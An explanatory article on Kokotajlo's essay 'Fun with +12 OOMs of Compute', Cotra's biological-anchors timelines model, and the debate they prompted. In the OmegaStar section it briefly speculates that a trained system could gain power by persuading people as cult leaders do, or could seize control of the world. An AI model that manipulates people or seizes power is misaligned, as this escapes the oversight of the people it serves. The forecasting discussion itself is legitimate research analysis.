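# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" and the argument for short AI timelines

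## The question the post asked and the forecast it was aimed at

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* is an essay on AI forecasting that the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo published on the online forum LessWrong in March 2021. Kokotajlo asks readers to suppose that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and to estimate how likely it is that researchers would have built world-changing AI by the end of 2020. His answer is 90%. He argues that anyone who agrees should expect such AI earlier than the leading forecast of the time implied. In that forecast, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, estimated a 50% chance of such AI by about 2050.

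The essay is part of a larger investigation into AI timelines. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes advanced AI might bring, commissioned the investigation from Kokotajlo.

### Compute, and what counts as transformative

Kokotajlo and Cotra both measure AI systems by their training compute, the total arithmetic a computer performs while the system learns. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train its 2020 text generator GPT-3, and DeepMind used about the same for AlphaStar, its 2019 player of the strategy game StarCraft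 II.

A better algorithm can do the same job with fewer operations, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2020. If a later method needs a tenth as many operations as the 2020 method, a run of 10^30 FLOP with the later method counts as 10^31 FLOP of effective compute.

Before either forecast, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term transformative AI (TAI) for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defining it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. TAI is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. In economic terms, Cotra has in mind something like a jump in world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

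### How Cotra's forecast works

To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using only the algorithms and ideas of 2020, and when somebody will be able to afford that much. Most of the report's work goes into the first estimate, a probability distribution called the training requirements distribution. Since nobody has trained such a model, Cotra starts from quantities in biology, the "anchors" of the title, and adjusts from there.

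Half of her six hypotheses concern neural networks of roughly brain-like scale. Cotra takes the human brain to perform around 10^15 FLOP per second and guesses that a transformative model would need about ten times that for every subjective second, meaning as much reading, seeing or acting as a person gets through in one second. From the proportions of existing networks she infers around 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training is then

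training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

where F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of training examples the model needs. With α at about 0.8, ten times as many parameters call for about six times as many examples. H is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds the system must act through, in each example, before it learns whether it did well.

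A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might have to wait years for it. The horizon H multiplies everything else in the formula, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty, with any value from one second to several years plausible. She thought short horizons might be enough because networks trained with feedback after seconds or minutes could take over a good deal of customer service and routine coding. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had also become very strong at the video game with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. The argument for long horizons is that a transformative system may need the human ability to master unfamiliar skills over months, which natural selection shaped over generations.

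Most real tasks mix skills of many horizons, which makes the effective horizon harder to estimate. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

Her other anchors bypass part or all of this reasoning:

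- **Human lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by roughly a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do, and reached a median of 10^27.
- **Genome.** Here the network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, but it trains on horizons of a year or more.
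- **Evolution.** Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation going on in all nervous systems at any moment, about 10^25 FLOP per second and much of it in tiny worms. The product is 10^41.

Cotra then adjusted for the fact that no one had yet built a transformative model. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and companies would have paid much more for a transformative model if they could have built one. She therefore gave essentially no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, which raised the lifetime median to 10^28.

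| Hypothesis | Typical horizon | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | not specified | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | not specified | 10^41 | 10% |
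| More than any of these | | | 10% |

The hypotheses' medians range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and each hypothesis has a wide spread around its median. The weights are judgement calls. Cotra put 90% on the evolution anchor or something requiring less compute being enough, and 80% on the long-horizon network or something requiring less, but allowed that another person might reasonably put the second figure near a third. The median of the weighted mixture is close to 10^35 FLOP.

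Turning compute requirements into dates takes three more trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the values Cotra used. Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until 2040, then slows towards a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years. Between 2025 and 2040, cheaper hardware gives a factor of 64, higher spending a factor of about 180, and algorithms that halve the requirement every three years a factor of 32. Multiplied together, these make the largest run about 370,000 times bigger in effective compute, or five and a half orders of magnitude.

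For each year, the model then calculates the probability that the affordable amount of compute exceeds the required amount. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, this is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 2100 figure could not exceed 90%, because she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century if even the evolution anchor's compute is not enough. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarized the 2020 result as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, and wrote that this had been close to her overall view.

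The dates are as uncertain as the compute. Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the resulting probabilities by 2036 as 2% on the conservative inputs, 18% on the best guess and 45% on the aggressive ones. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 forum post that released the report, Cotra warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux" and that most of her effort had gone into the structure. The structure has lasted better than the numbers, and Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s but its headline date no longer plausible.

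### The Compute Fairy

Kokotajlo accepted the structure of Cotra's report, which he called the best writing on timelines he knew of, and he described his own view as Cotra's with exceptions. The important exception was the training requirements distribution, and he used a story to try to change readers' intuitions about it.

Kokotajlo imagines that a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes all computers twelve orders of magnitude faster. The deep learning boom of the next five years still happens, but on a far larger scale. DeepMind and OpenAI use 10^35 FLOP on AlphaStar and GPT-3 instead of 10^23. Ordinary academic and industrial projects use about 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^20, and a student with a laptop also has a trillion times more compute. Faster processors alone would not have allowed this, because they would mostly sit waiting for data. Kokotajlo later added a note that the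 fairy multiplies memory, bandwidth and every other ingredient of compute by the same factor.

Question One reads, "In this hypothetical, what sorts of things could AI projects build?" Kokotajlo suggested that readers set a five-minute timer and think before reading on. He then offered five systems of his own, ranging from an enormous game-playing system to a rerun of evolution. Question Two reads, "In this hypothetical, what's the probability that TAI appears by end of 2020?" He asked readers to ignore side effects that would spoil the exercise, such as people taking AI safety more seriously or concluding from the fairy's visit that they live in a simulation.

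Question Two is a vivid substitute for asking how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020's algorithms and ideas. Cotra's distribution gives this probability directly, so readers can replace her answer with their own in her model. The match is close but not exact. Cotra estimates the compute needed to train one model, after researchers have had two to five years to work out how. The fairy speeds up every experiment that anyone runs in those five years, and some of those experiments might turn up better methods than 2020 had. A reader who takes the story literally may therefore give a probability that is somewhat too high for Cotra's model.

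The story also reverses the usual forecasting question. Forecasters tend to pick a technology and ask how much compute it would need, and each of Cotra's hypotheses has this form. Kokotajlo fixes the amount of compute and asks what people could build with it. A reviewer in the comments under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* explained that forecasters who start from a technology assume it is a sensible use of the resources, and that fixing the compute makes it easier to notice a way to achieve the same thing with less, or something better with the same amount.

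This bears directly on Cotra's estimate because she was looking for a minimum, the compute needed by the most efficient approach that works. If a brain-sized network with year-long horizons needs 10^38 FLOP, 10^35 could still be plenty for some other design. The reversal also has a weakness: a list of imagined designs lowers the estimate only if at least one of them would work, and none can be tested within the thought experiment. Kokotajlo agreed with the reviewer's point but thought the post was valuable mainly because it put a number on a disagreement that people had been having in vague terms.

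### Why 10^35 FLOP

The disagreement, stated vaguely, was about whether more compute is all that transformative AI needs. Kokotajlo thought that question was too easy, because with unlimited compute the answer is plainly yes. Neural networks can in theory approximate any function, and a large enough search would find the right architecture. He concluded that people must disagree about whether a "large but not too large" amount of compute would be enough, and he proposed 10^35 FLOP as that amount.

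The figure of 10^35 FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020 and falls at about the middle of Cotra's distribution, so her forecast corresponds to an answer of 50% to Question Two. Kokotajlo found the median by measuring the chart in her report with a ruler, and he said he would be surprised if the true share of probability below 10^35 were under 45% or over 55%. He checked the reading against her weights. The medium-horizon hypothesis has a weight of 30% and is centred at about 10^34.5. The hypotheses that require less compute total 35%, as do those that require more, including "more than any of these". Adding half of the 30% to the lower 35% gives 50%, which puts the median near 10^34.5. The overlapping tails of the neighbouring hypotheses raise it slightly.

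The number is otherwise arbitrary. Kokotajlo recommended arguing about 10^29 instead if everyone in a group already thinks 10^35 would be enough. He expected a scaled-up GPT to pass human level at predicting text at that point. If nobody in the group thinks 10^35 would be enough, he recommended 10^41, which is enough to repeat evolution without shortcuts.

Kokotajlo chose this question after finding that most of his other objections to Cotra's report barely changed its final date. He had read the report several times, annotated it, and started several documents of objections. One objection concerned hardware prices. Cotra expected the price of compute to fall more slowly than under Moore's law, the long-run trend of exponential improvement in chips, because progress had recently slowed. Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that the old trend would resume, but putting a full return to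 it into her spreadsheet moved the median only from about 2050 to about 2045. He estimated that raising the answer to Question Two from 50% to 80% moved it about twice as far, so he dropped the smaller objections and wrote the post about that question.

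## The five imagined systems and whether they would be transformative

Kokotajlo's answer of 90% rests on five systems that he thought people could build with 10^35 FLOP and the methods of 2020. He asked readers to picture each as experts would build it after practising at smaller scale, since he is not an AI scientist and expected to get details wrong. Two are enlarged versions of AlphaStar and GPT-3. The other three are huge automated searches, one using simulated evolution, one exploring engineering designs and one exploring models of the brain. He rounded his calculations freely, in one case by a factor of six.

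### OmegaStar

AlphaStar has about 10^8 parameters, about a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* compares playing against it to playing against a tiny insect. OmegaStar is a similar network with 10^7 times as many parameters, roughly the size of a human brain. Training it on as much StarCraft as AlphaStar played would take 10^7 times AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, or 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo treats that as the most compute it would need to match AlphaStar, because larger networks usually need less data to reach a given standard. Some of the people he consulted worried that networks trained by trial and error might get worse with size, because the training signal can fade as it passes through a large network.

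OmegaStar then learns all 30,000 or so games on the online store Steam, with as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. It plays them in rotation so that learning one game does not erase what it learned from another. Kokotajlo hoped that such a large network would pick up general skills that carry over between games, which researchers call transfer learning. Training on the games takes 30,000 × 10^30 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP. He gives this as 10^34, a tenth of the budget, but it is nearly a third.

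The rest of the compute goes to predicting text, images and video from the whole internet, and to chatting with billions of people to keep them engaged. Text prediction takes comparatively little compute. Kokotajlo cites an extrapolation in which a brain-sized network like GPT-3 predicts words as well as a person after 10^30 FLOP. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on a draft, thought 10^27 might be enough if progress on the most relevant tests continued at its recent pace.

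If AlphaStar had the right amount of data for its size, Cotra's formula implies that OmegaStar would have somewhat too little training data. The formula has an exponent of 0.8, so a network 10^7 times larger than AlphaStar needs about 400,000 times as much data, but the Steam library provides 30,000 times as much. Training on enough data would bring the total to about 4 × 10^35 FLOP, four times the budget.

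In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Adam, writing also for Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, considered whether people would be the bottleneck. One of the three remembered that DeepMind had designed AlphaStar's rewards by hand, which would be a lot of work for 30,000 games. They then found that AlphaStar had learned from records of human play, which they thought solved at least part of the problem.

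A commenter on that review raised the more serious objection that winning a game of StarCraft takes thousands of actions, while winning a war might take billions, with much more to see and hear at each step. In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon, so going from thousands of steps to billions would add six OOMs and raise the compute for OmegaStar's games to 3 × 10^40 FLOP. The commenter concluded that a corrected estimate would look much like Cotra's.

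Kokotajlo replied that a system which had mastered thousands of shorter games would acquire much of its long-range planning ability without further training. He also thought it could gain power without robots or warfare, by persuading people as politicians, chief executives and cult leaders do. The commenter thought these last points helped Kokotajlo's case more than transfer did. But the commenter was asking whether OmegaStar could seize control of the world, and a system could transform the economy without being able to do that.

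### Amp(GPT-7)

The second system begins with GPT-7, a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points drawn from the world's text, audio and video. Both numbers are almost a million times GPT-3's. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each data point, so the total is about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, which Kokotajlo gives as 10^34.

Kokotajlo estimated GPT-7's abilities by extrapolating trends from earlier GPT models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and GPT-3's loss was about half that of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series. Extrapolation put GPT-7's loss at about a quarter of GPT-3's, so he asked readers to imagine an improvement twice as large as the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3. The same trends implied that a model only 10^4 times larger than GPT-3, with 10^4 times the training, would do nearly as well as possible on the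 tasks OpenAI had used to test GPT-3.

The "Amp" stands for amplification. Members of the public write a library of functions, each a prompt that gets GPT-7 to do one small job, such as splitting a vague question into concrete ones or scoring a text for accuracy. Other functions search the web, click on links or train a new copy of GPT-7 on chosen data. Larger functions call smaller ones. A fact-checker, for example, divides an article into paragraphs, extracts the claims from each, writes search queries, and checks the claims against the results. Kokotajlo called these structures bureaucracies. The largest would run continuously, taking in news, writing notes to itself, and making and carrying out plans, much as AI agents do today.

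An evolutionary search then improves the bureaucracies. The project runs 50,000 of them for 10^8 calls each, which is about three years if a call counts as a subjective second. It keeps and varies the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × (6 × 10^17 FLOP per call) = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

This exceeds the budget even before counting the compute needed to train GPT-7. But a commenter noticed that six FLOP per parameter is the figure for training, which includes working out how to adjust the parameters, and that running a finished model takes two. The search therefore takes 5 × 10^34 FLOP, and the whole project about 1.1 × 10^35, almost exactly what the fairy allows.

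The same commenter found an error in the other direction: the calculation treats each call as a single token (a word or piece of a word), but a function that checks a claim would have to read and write many more. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP. Keeping to the original amount of compute would mean cutting the search to about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations. The search could still be useful at that size, but nobody knows how many generations it needs.

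Adam asked why the model should be GPT-7 and not GPT-8 or GPT-9. The trends covered tasks on which GPT-3 had already improved a lot, and the reviewers knew of no good reason to expect a later model to master tasks on which GPT-3 had not improved much. Kokotajlo had also worried that the choice of tasks was biased. He pointed to a separate test on real admissions exams, where GPT-3 got about half the questions right and did far better than its smaller versions, though answering exam questions is far less demanding than running a bureaucracy for three years.

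### Crystal Nights

OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would both fall short if neural networks lack some ingredient of human intelligence that making them larger cannot add. Crystal Nights, named after a Greg Egan short story, is meant to find that ingredient by repeating evolution. The project fills a planet-sized virtual world with simple creatures whose bodies and minds vary and lets them breed and compete, for a billion simulated years if necessary.

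Cotra put the cost of repeating evolution at 10^41 FLOP, so the search has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo proposed several ways to achieve this:

- Start with large-brained land animals. Cotra's estimate assumes that the average ancestor had a brain about the size of a nematode worm's, and he guessed that skipping the early stages would save at least one or two OOMs.
- Give the creatures magic traits that favour intelligence and culture. They might come back to life several times or pass on what their brains have learned to their offspring, and large brains should cost them little energy.
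- Step in for the good of the species, for instance by stopping an arms race over antler size, raising the mutation rate, or shaking up a species that has stopped improving.
- Select for intelligence directly, with monoliths that hand out food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles. Kokotajlo's comparison was with dog breeding, which works much faster than natural selection did on wolves.

Only the first item has a number, so the others, along with any ideas that experts might add, must supply the remaining four or five OOMs. The target is also uncertain. An earlier estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ranged from 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, so the required reduction in compute could be anywhere from a factor of 10^3 to a factor of 10^16. Cotra's figure also covers only the creatures' nervous systems, while Kokotajlo's budget must cover simulating the world around them as well.

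A commenter who worked in aerospace doubted that anyone could build a good enough virtual world. Kokotajlo answered that it only needs to be complex in the right ways, not accurate, and that the scientists in the story choose physics that is easy to compute and favours intelligence. The commenter accepted this, noting that people play video games well even when the physics is unrealistic.

Kokotajlo later estimated the compute another way, by asking how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce a species as intelligent as ours. He suggested that the project would work if the answer is under a trillion. A chimpanzee lifetime takes roughly 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, so a trillion lifetimes would take 10^35 FLOP, which is within the available compute. He thought OmegaStar might serve as the chimpanzee. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy,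 objected that the argument depends heavily on starting at chimpanzee level. Conversation can't show whether a model has reached that level, since chimpanzees cannot talk. Kokotajlo agreed that even if the step from chimpanzee to human were easy, the step from GPT-3 to human might not be.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested using the compute to search for better designs through meta-learning, in which one learning system designs another, rather than through evolution. Features that networks learn have outperformed those that engineers design, and Krueger expected learning algorithms to be better when learned too. He gave only about a 15% chance that current techniques were close to the best possible. Kokotajlo was keen to add meta-learning to his list.

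### Skunkworks

Skunkworks applies automated search to engineering. It is modeled on the process that produced a set of antennas flown on a NASA spacecraft in the 2000s. A program generated designs, simulated their performance, altered the best and tried again. A pair of the contractor's conventional antennas was 38% efficient, while a pair of the evolved ones reached 93% and took three person-months to design and build instead of five. With a trillion times more compute, engineers could use a million times more on each simulation to make it much more detailed, and still test 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations. A copy of OmegaStar might direct the search.

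Kokotajlo was not sure Skunkworks would be a big deal. He suggested that it might design nanomachines, given the success of DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2. He also suggested that it could help small states and private groups build weapons of mass destruction. Those weapons would be dangerous but would not amount to a new industrial revolution.

The aerospace commenter's main objection applied here. Many of the problems the commenter worked on, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, were limited by a lack of good experimental data, and extra compute cannot correct a simulation whose physics nobody has measured. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He argued that today's simulations are accurate enough to be useful and that better ones would be more useful, but he did not know whether they would be useful enough to be transformative.

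### Neuromorph

For the last system, Kokotajlo proposes scanning a human brain, building a simulation that resembles the scan, and filling in whatever the scanner missed with random but biologically plausible detail. He uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which requires 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron. Simulating a brain of about 100 billion neurons therefore takes roughly 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a simulated year. The first brains would probably produce gibberish, so the project would run 100,000 of them for a year each, adjust the settings, and repeat this 100,000 times. The total is about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, comfortably within the compute budget.

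Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that if this could work for people, someone should already have done it for a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating them for a day takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP, so simulating 100 generations of 100 worms would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost about $3 at the time. As far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a simulation as impressive as a worm.

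Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, though he still gave it more than an even chance. He expected the search to first produce something like an ordinary brain-sized neural network, full of glitches, and then improve on it. He did not expect it to recreate the person in the scanner. He also argued that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than humans. Every worm has the same neurons in the same places, so its genes can specify each one. The human genome is much too small to do this, so it relies on general rules, which leaves the search fewer details per neuron to discover.

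Shah pointed out that even if a worm is a hundred times harder per neuron, the experiment costs only $300. Researchers had also tried evolutionary search on worm models, though probably with less compute. Neither Shah nor Kokotajlo had read enough of the worm literature to settle the matter.

Shah's underlying worry was the number of unknowns. A scan would not show how the neurons connect, how signals enter the brain, or much else. Guessing at these details would only ever produce gibberish, and searching every combination would take more compute than the project has. Kokotajlo thought this was too pessimistic because people had told him that neural networks "want to work" and that many different arrangements learn something. He may be right, but Neuromorph would add little to OmegaStar if it ended up as an ordinary neural network with some biological features.

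### From inputs to outcomes

The reviewer who had praised Kokotajlo for starting from a fixed amount of compute was much less convinced by the five systems. The reviewer wrote that the examples "describe inputs, not outcomes". In the reviewer's view, Kokotajlo gives each system 12 OOMs of extra compute and leaves readers to infer that something this large must be powerful, which is what the examples should establish. The reviewer thought the Skunkworks example amounted to claiming that more compute would presumably help engineering simulations.

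Amp(GPT-7) had the same problem, and a small version of the project was already feasible. The reviewer estimated that a project with a budget the size of GPT-3's could evolve 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations, running each for a subjective day. If a day is 86,400 one-token calls to GPT-3, and each call takes two FLOP for each of the model's 175 billion parameters, the search would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of the 3.14 × 10^23 used to train GPT-3. Nobody had done this, and Kokotajlo's description gave no reason why 1,600 generations would be too few or 50,000 enough.

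Kokotajlo accepted that he had described how to train the systems and left the conclusions to the reader. He wanted to keep the essay short and hoped that people would attack particular designs in the comments. He was also uneasy about publishing plans for powerful AI, so he chose +12 OOMs over +6 and did not argue forcefully that the designs would work.

The argument he left out begins with scaling trends. Performance on many tests had improved smoothly as models grew, so extending the trends gives a forecast of what a much larger model could do. New abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, had also appeared along the way, and he expected more of them, so the forecast should be too low. He thought nobody could have made the same case in 2010, when there were no such trends to extend and experts would have doubted that Amp(GPT-7) could write a grammatical sentence.

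Carlsmith was not persuaded that the trends would lead where Kokotajlo expected. He cited DeepMind's 2021 tests of its language model Gopher, in which greater size helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other tasks, though he acknowledged that other results were also relevant. The two agreed that the trends would probably continue for several more OOMs, but disagreed about whether a model that predicts text superbly and passes every multiple-choice test would also be able to plan and act in the world.

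Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, asked how OmegaStar or GPT-7 would transform anything. Kokotajlo expected both to be capable planners that understood their own situation, and thought that they and their successors could automate a significant part of the economy and speed up AI research. To check such a claim, he suggested listing the skills it requires, then asking whether the training rewards them and whether the network is large enough and trains long enough to learn them. Nearly all of his published arithmetic concerns network size and training length. He had not worked through the harder question of whether playing Steam games rewards the skills of a scientist or a manager.

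Going only by his own reasoning, Kokotajlo would nonetheless have answered 99% to Question Two, because he could not describe a remotely plausible world in which all five systems failed. He lowered this to 90% out of caution and respect for other people's judgement. He had expected many readers to answer 50% or less, and was surprised when early respondents to his poll agreed with him.

After more conversations, Kokotajlo found people who put the probability below 80%, and he listed ways in which 12 OOMs might not be enough. The first was a break in the scaling laws. GPT models had improved steadily over about five OOMs, but they might level off, as LSTMs, an older type of network, arguably had. He put the chance of this within the next six OOMs at about 20%. If it happened, he thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail, and OmegaStar would probably fail too. That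 makes about a 16% chance that Amp(GPT-7) fails for this reason, and the chance over all 12 OOMs can only be higher.

Kokotajlo thought the other three systems would be less affected by such a break. But he conceded to Carlsmith that Skunkworks and Neuromorph were less plausible and did not add much to the total probability. So if scaling fails, most of the remaining case depends on Crystal Nights and on research programmes that nobody had yet described.

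## From "12 orders of magnitude is enough" to an earlier date

Kokotajlo's 90% is a claim about compute, and turning it into a date takes two more steps. One is to decide how to distribute the probability over amounts of compute below 10^35 FLOP, since training runs will pass 10^29 long before they reach 10^35. The other is to estimate how fast training runs will grow. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* addresses the distribution in a footnote, and much of the later argument was about whether that footnote was right.

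The agreement in the reader poll only weakly supports the 90% figure. The poll asked for an inside view, the answer a person would give before allowing for unknown unknowns or other people's disagreement, so its results should be compared with Kokotajlo's 99%. The respondents had also just read five descriptions of powerful systems and no argument for a low number.

### The redistribution calculation

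Kokotajlo worked his example with 80% instead of his own 90%. Cotra has half of her probability below 10^35 FLOP, so a reader who answers 80% has to move 30 percentage points from above that mark to below it. The simplest way is to keep the shape of her distribution below 10^35 and raise every part of it by the same factor:

0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6

In her model, the probability for each year is the share of the distribution that is affordable by then. The probability for each year before affordable compute reaches 10^35, around her median date, therefore also rises by a factor of 1.6. The date she gave 30% now has a probability of 0.30 × 1.6 = 48%. Kokotajlo read that date off her spreadsheet as a little after 2040, so the median moves about ten years earlier, from a little after 2050.

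The same arithmetic works for other answers. The medians for 65% and 90% below are rough interpolations between Cotra's figures.

| Answer to Question Two | Factor | Cotra's old percentile at the new median | New median | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Cotra) | 1.0 | 50% | soon after 2050 | 8% |
| 65% | 1.3 | 38% | mid-2040s | 10% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 31% | soon after 2040 | 13% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 28% | about 2040 | 14% |

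Raising the probability that 12 orders of magnitude is enough from 80% to 90% brings the median forward by only a year or two. Even certainty that 10^35 FLOP would be enough would only double Cotra's probability for 2030, from 8% to 16%. Kokotajlo gave about 50% by 2030, so this calculation can't account for most of his figure.

Kokotajlo called the calculation conservative, partly because his own answer was higher than 80% and partly because keeping the shape of Cotra's distribution gives a silly result at 10^35. The probability is 1.6 times her figure just below that point and 0.4 times her figure just above it, so it drops by a factor of four at an arbitrary number. With an answer of 90%, it drops by a factor of nine. He thought a sensible distribution would start to fall several OOMs earlier and taper off smoothly, which moves probability towards lower compute requirements and earlier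 dates. He later estimated that someone who answers 80% would have a median in the late 2030s.

### Whether anyone needs to have 10^35 FLOP

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret agreed in their review that the five systems were worrying and should shift probability down towards 10^35, but they did not see why this should shorten anyone's timelines. They wrote that the essay mattered only if +12 OOMs could plausibly arrive soon, which Kokotajlo had not argued. From a quick look at Cotra's report, they gathered that most of its hardware progress would come from technologies that did not yet work or could not yet scale. It seemed to them that Kokotajlo was assuming hardware breakthroughs to avoid having to assume software ones.

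The three thought Kokotajlo's note extending the fairy's gift to memory and bandwidth made this worse, because bandwidth grows much more slowly than compute. Adam added that some readers might reasonably lengthen their timelines if the most convincing routes to transformative AI need computers that nobody will have for a long time. The three acknowledged that they had not studied Cotra's report in full.

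Other readers had similar doubts. One commenter, assuming a million erased bits per operation, calculated that 10^35 FLOP would take 10,000 times the yearly electricity production of the United States, even at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Vasco Grilo redid the calculation with the same assumption and got about 19 times US production, or nearly three times the world's. Abram Demski pointed out that at the older historical rate of one OOM every six or seven years, twelve OOMs would take about 75 years.

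Kokotajlo replied to the reviewers that he did not expect +12 OOMs, or anything close, anytime soon. In Cotra's framework, the near-term forecast depends on how much probability lies in the first six or so OOMs. Kokotajlo argued that, other things being equal, someone who thinks twelve would very likely be enough should put more probability in that range than someone who thinks twelve probably would not be. He told Demski that he expected compute to grow faster than the old trend, because spending would rise as transformative AI came closer. He was confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six OOMs were enough with 2020's ideas, and he thought the same was probably true of eight.

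This answers the objection as the reviewers first put it. The limits on energy and bandwidth still matter to anyone whose median is at +10 or +12 OOMs, since that person expects the world to achieve most of that increase, partly through better algorithms. They matter much less to the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

One of the reviewers then admitted misreading Kokotajlo's claim that most of the probability should lie "by the 10^35 mark" as a claim that it should lie at that mark. But the reviewer also raised a new objection, that showing how to make something with a trillion dollars gives no reason to think anyone can make it with a million. The reviewer argued that if the five systems would work with much less compute, Kokotajlo should have described versions that used less, and that otherwise the systems were evidence only about requirements close to 10^35.

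### Bridges and coins

Kokotajlo answered with an example about a bridge. Suppose a person hears that a town is building one and can only guess that it will take between 10^2 and 10^9 tons of steel. The person then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, and concludes that the town's bridge almost certainly won't need more than about 10^5. The person should then renormalize, which means spreading the probability that was above 10^5 across all the remaining possibilities in proportion to how likely they were before, rather than piling it up just below 10^5. If each of the seven factors of ten was equally likely at the start, the chance that the bridge needs between 100 and 1,000 tons rises from a seventh to a third, even though the record-breaking bridge was far larger than that.

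Kokotajlo granted that his essay was less clean evidence. Readers might suspect that he wrote about +12 because he had no good case for +6. His calculations for Crystal Nights also count against a small version of it, because with 10^29 FLOP the search would have to be a trillion times more efficient than evolution, instead of a million times. But he thought the essay was mostly evidence that the requirement was not above +12, and that it gave little evidence about whether +6 would be enough.

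The reviewer accepted that updating works this way, but pointed out that people's beliefs may be more complicated. Someone might assign a probability to each route to transformative AI and separately forecast how long each would take. The essay could convince this person that scaling up current methods would take less compute than they had thought, without convincing them that this route would produce transformative AI first.

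Another commenter made the problem precise with a game using two fair coins. A player scores 1 point if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 points when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 points are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. If the player then sees that the second coin has landed heads, 3 points is ruled out. Renormalizing the remaining probabilities gives 67% for 1 point and 33% for 2. But the coins are independent, so the chance of scoring 1 point is still 50%, and all of the probability from 3 points should go to 2 points.

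Kokotajlo noticed that renormalizing works if the player starts from the four ways the coins can land. Seeing the second coin land heads rules out the 3-point outcome and half of the ways to score 1 point. He was right about the coins, and the example also shows what he needed to establish about AI. Multiplying Cotra's whole distribution by 1.6 is correct only if becoming convinced that 10^35 FLOP is enough doesn't change how likely the low requirements are relative to those just under 10^35.

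The commenter did not think it would. Perhaps 80% of the commenter's own probability for requirements below +4 OOMs rested on surprises, such as methods that combine unexpectedly well, and the other 20% on the straightforward scaling that Kokotajlo described. If the factor of 1.6 applies only to the scaling part, the total rises by 12% instead of 60%, and a probability like Cotra's 8% for 2030 becomes 9% instead of 13%.

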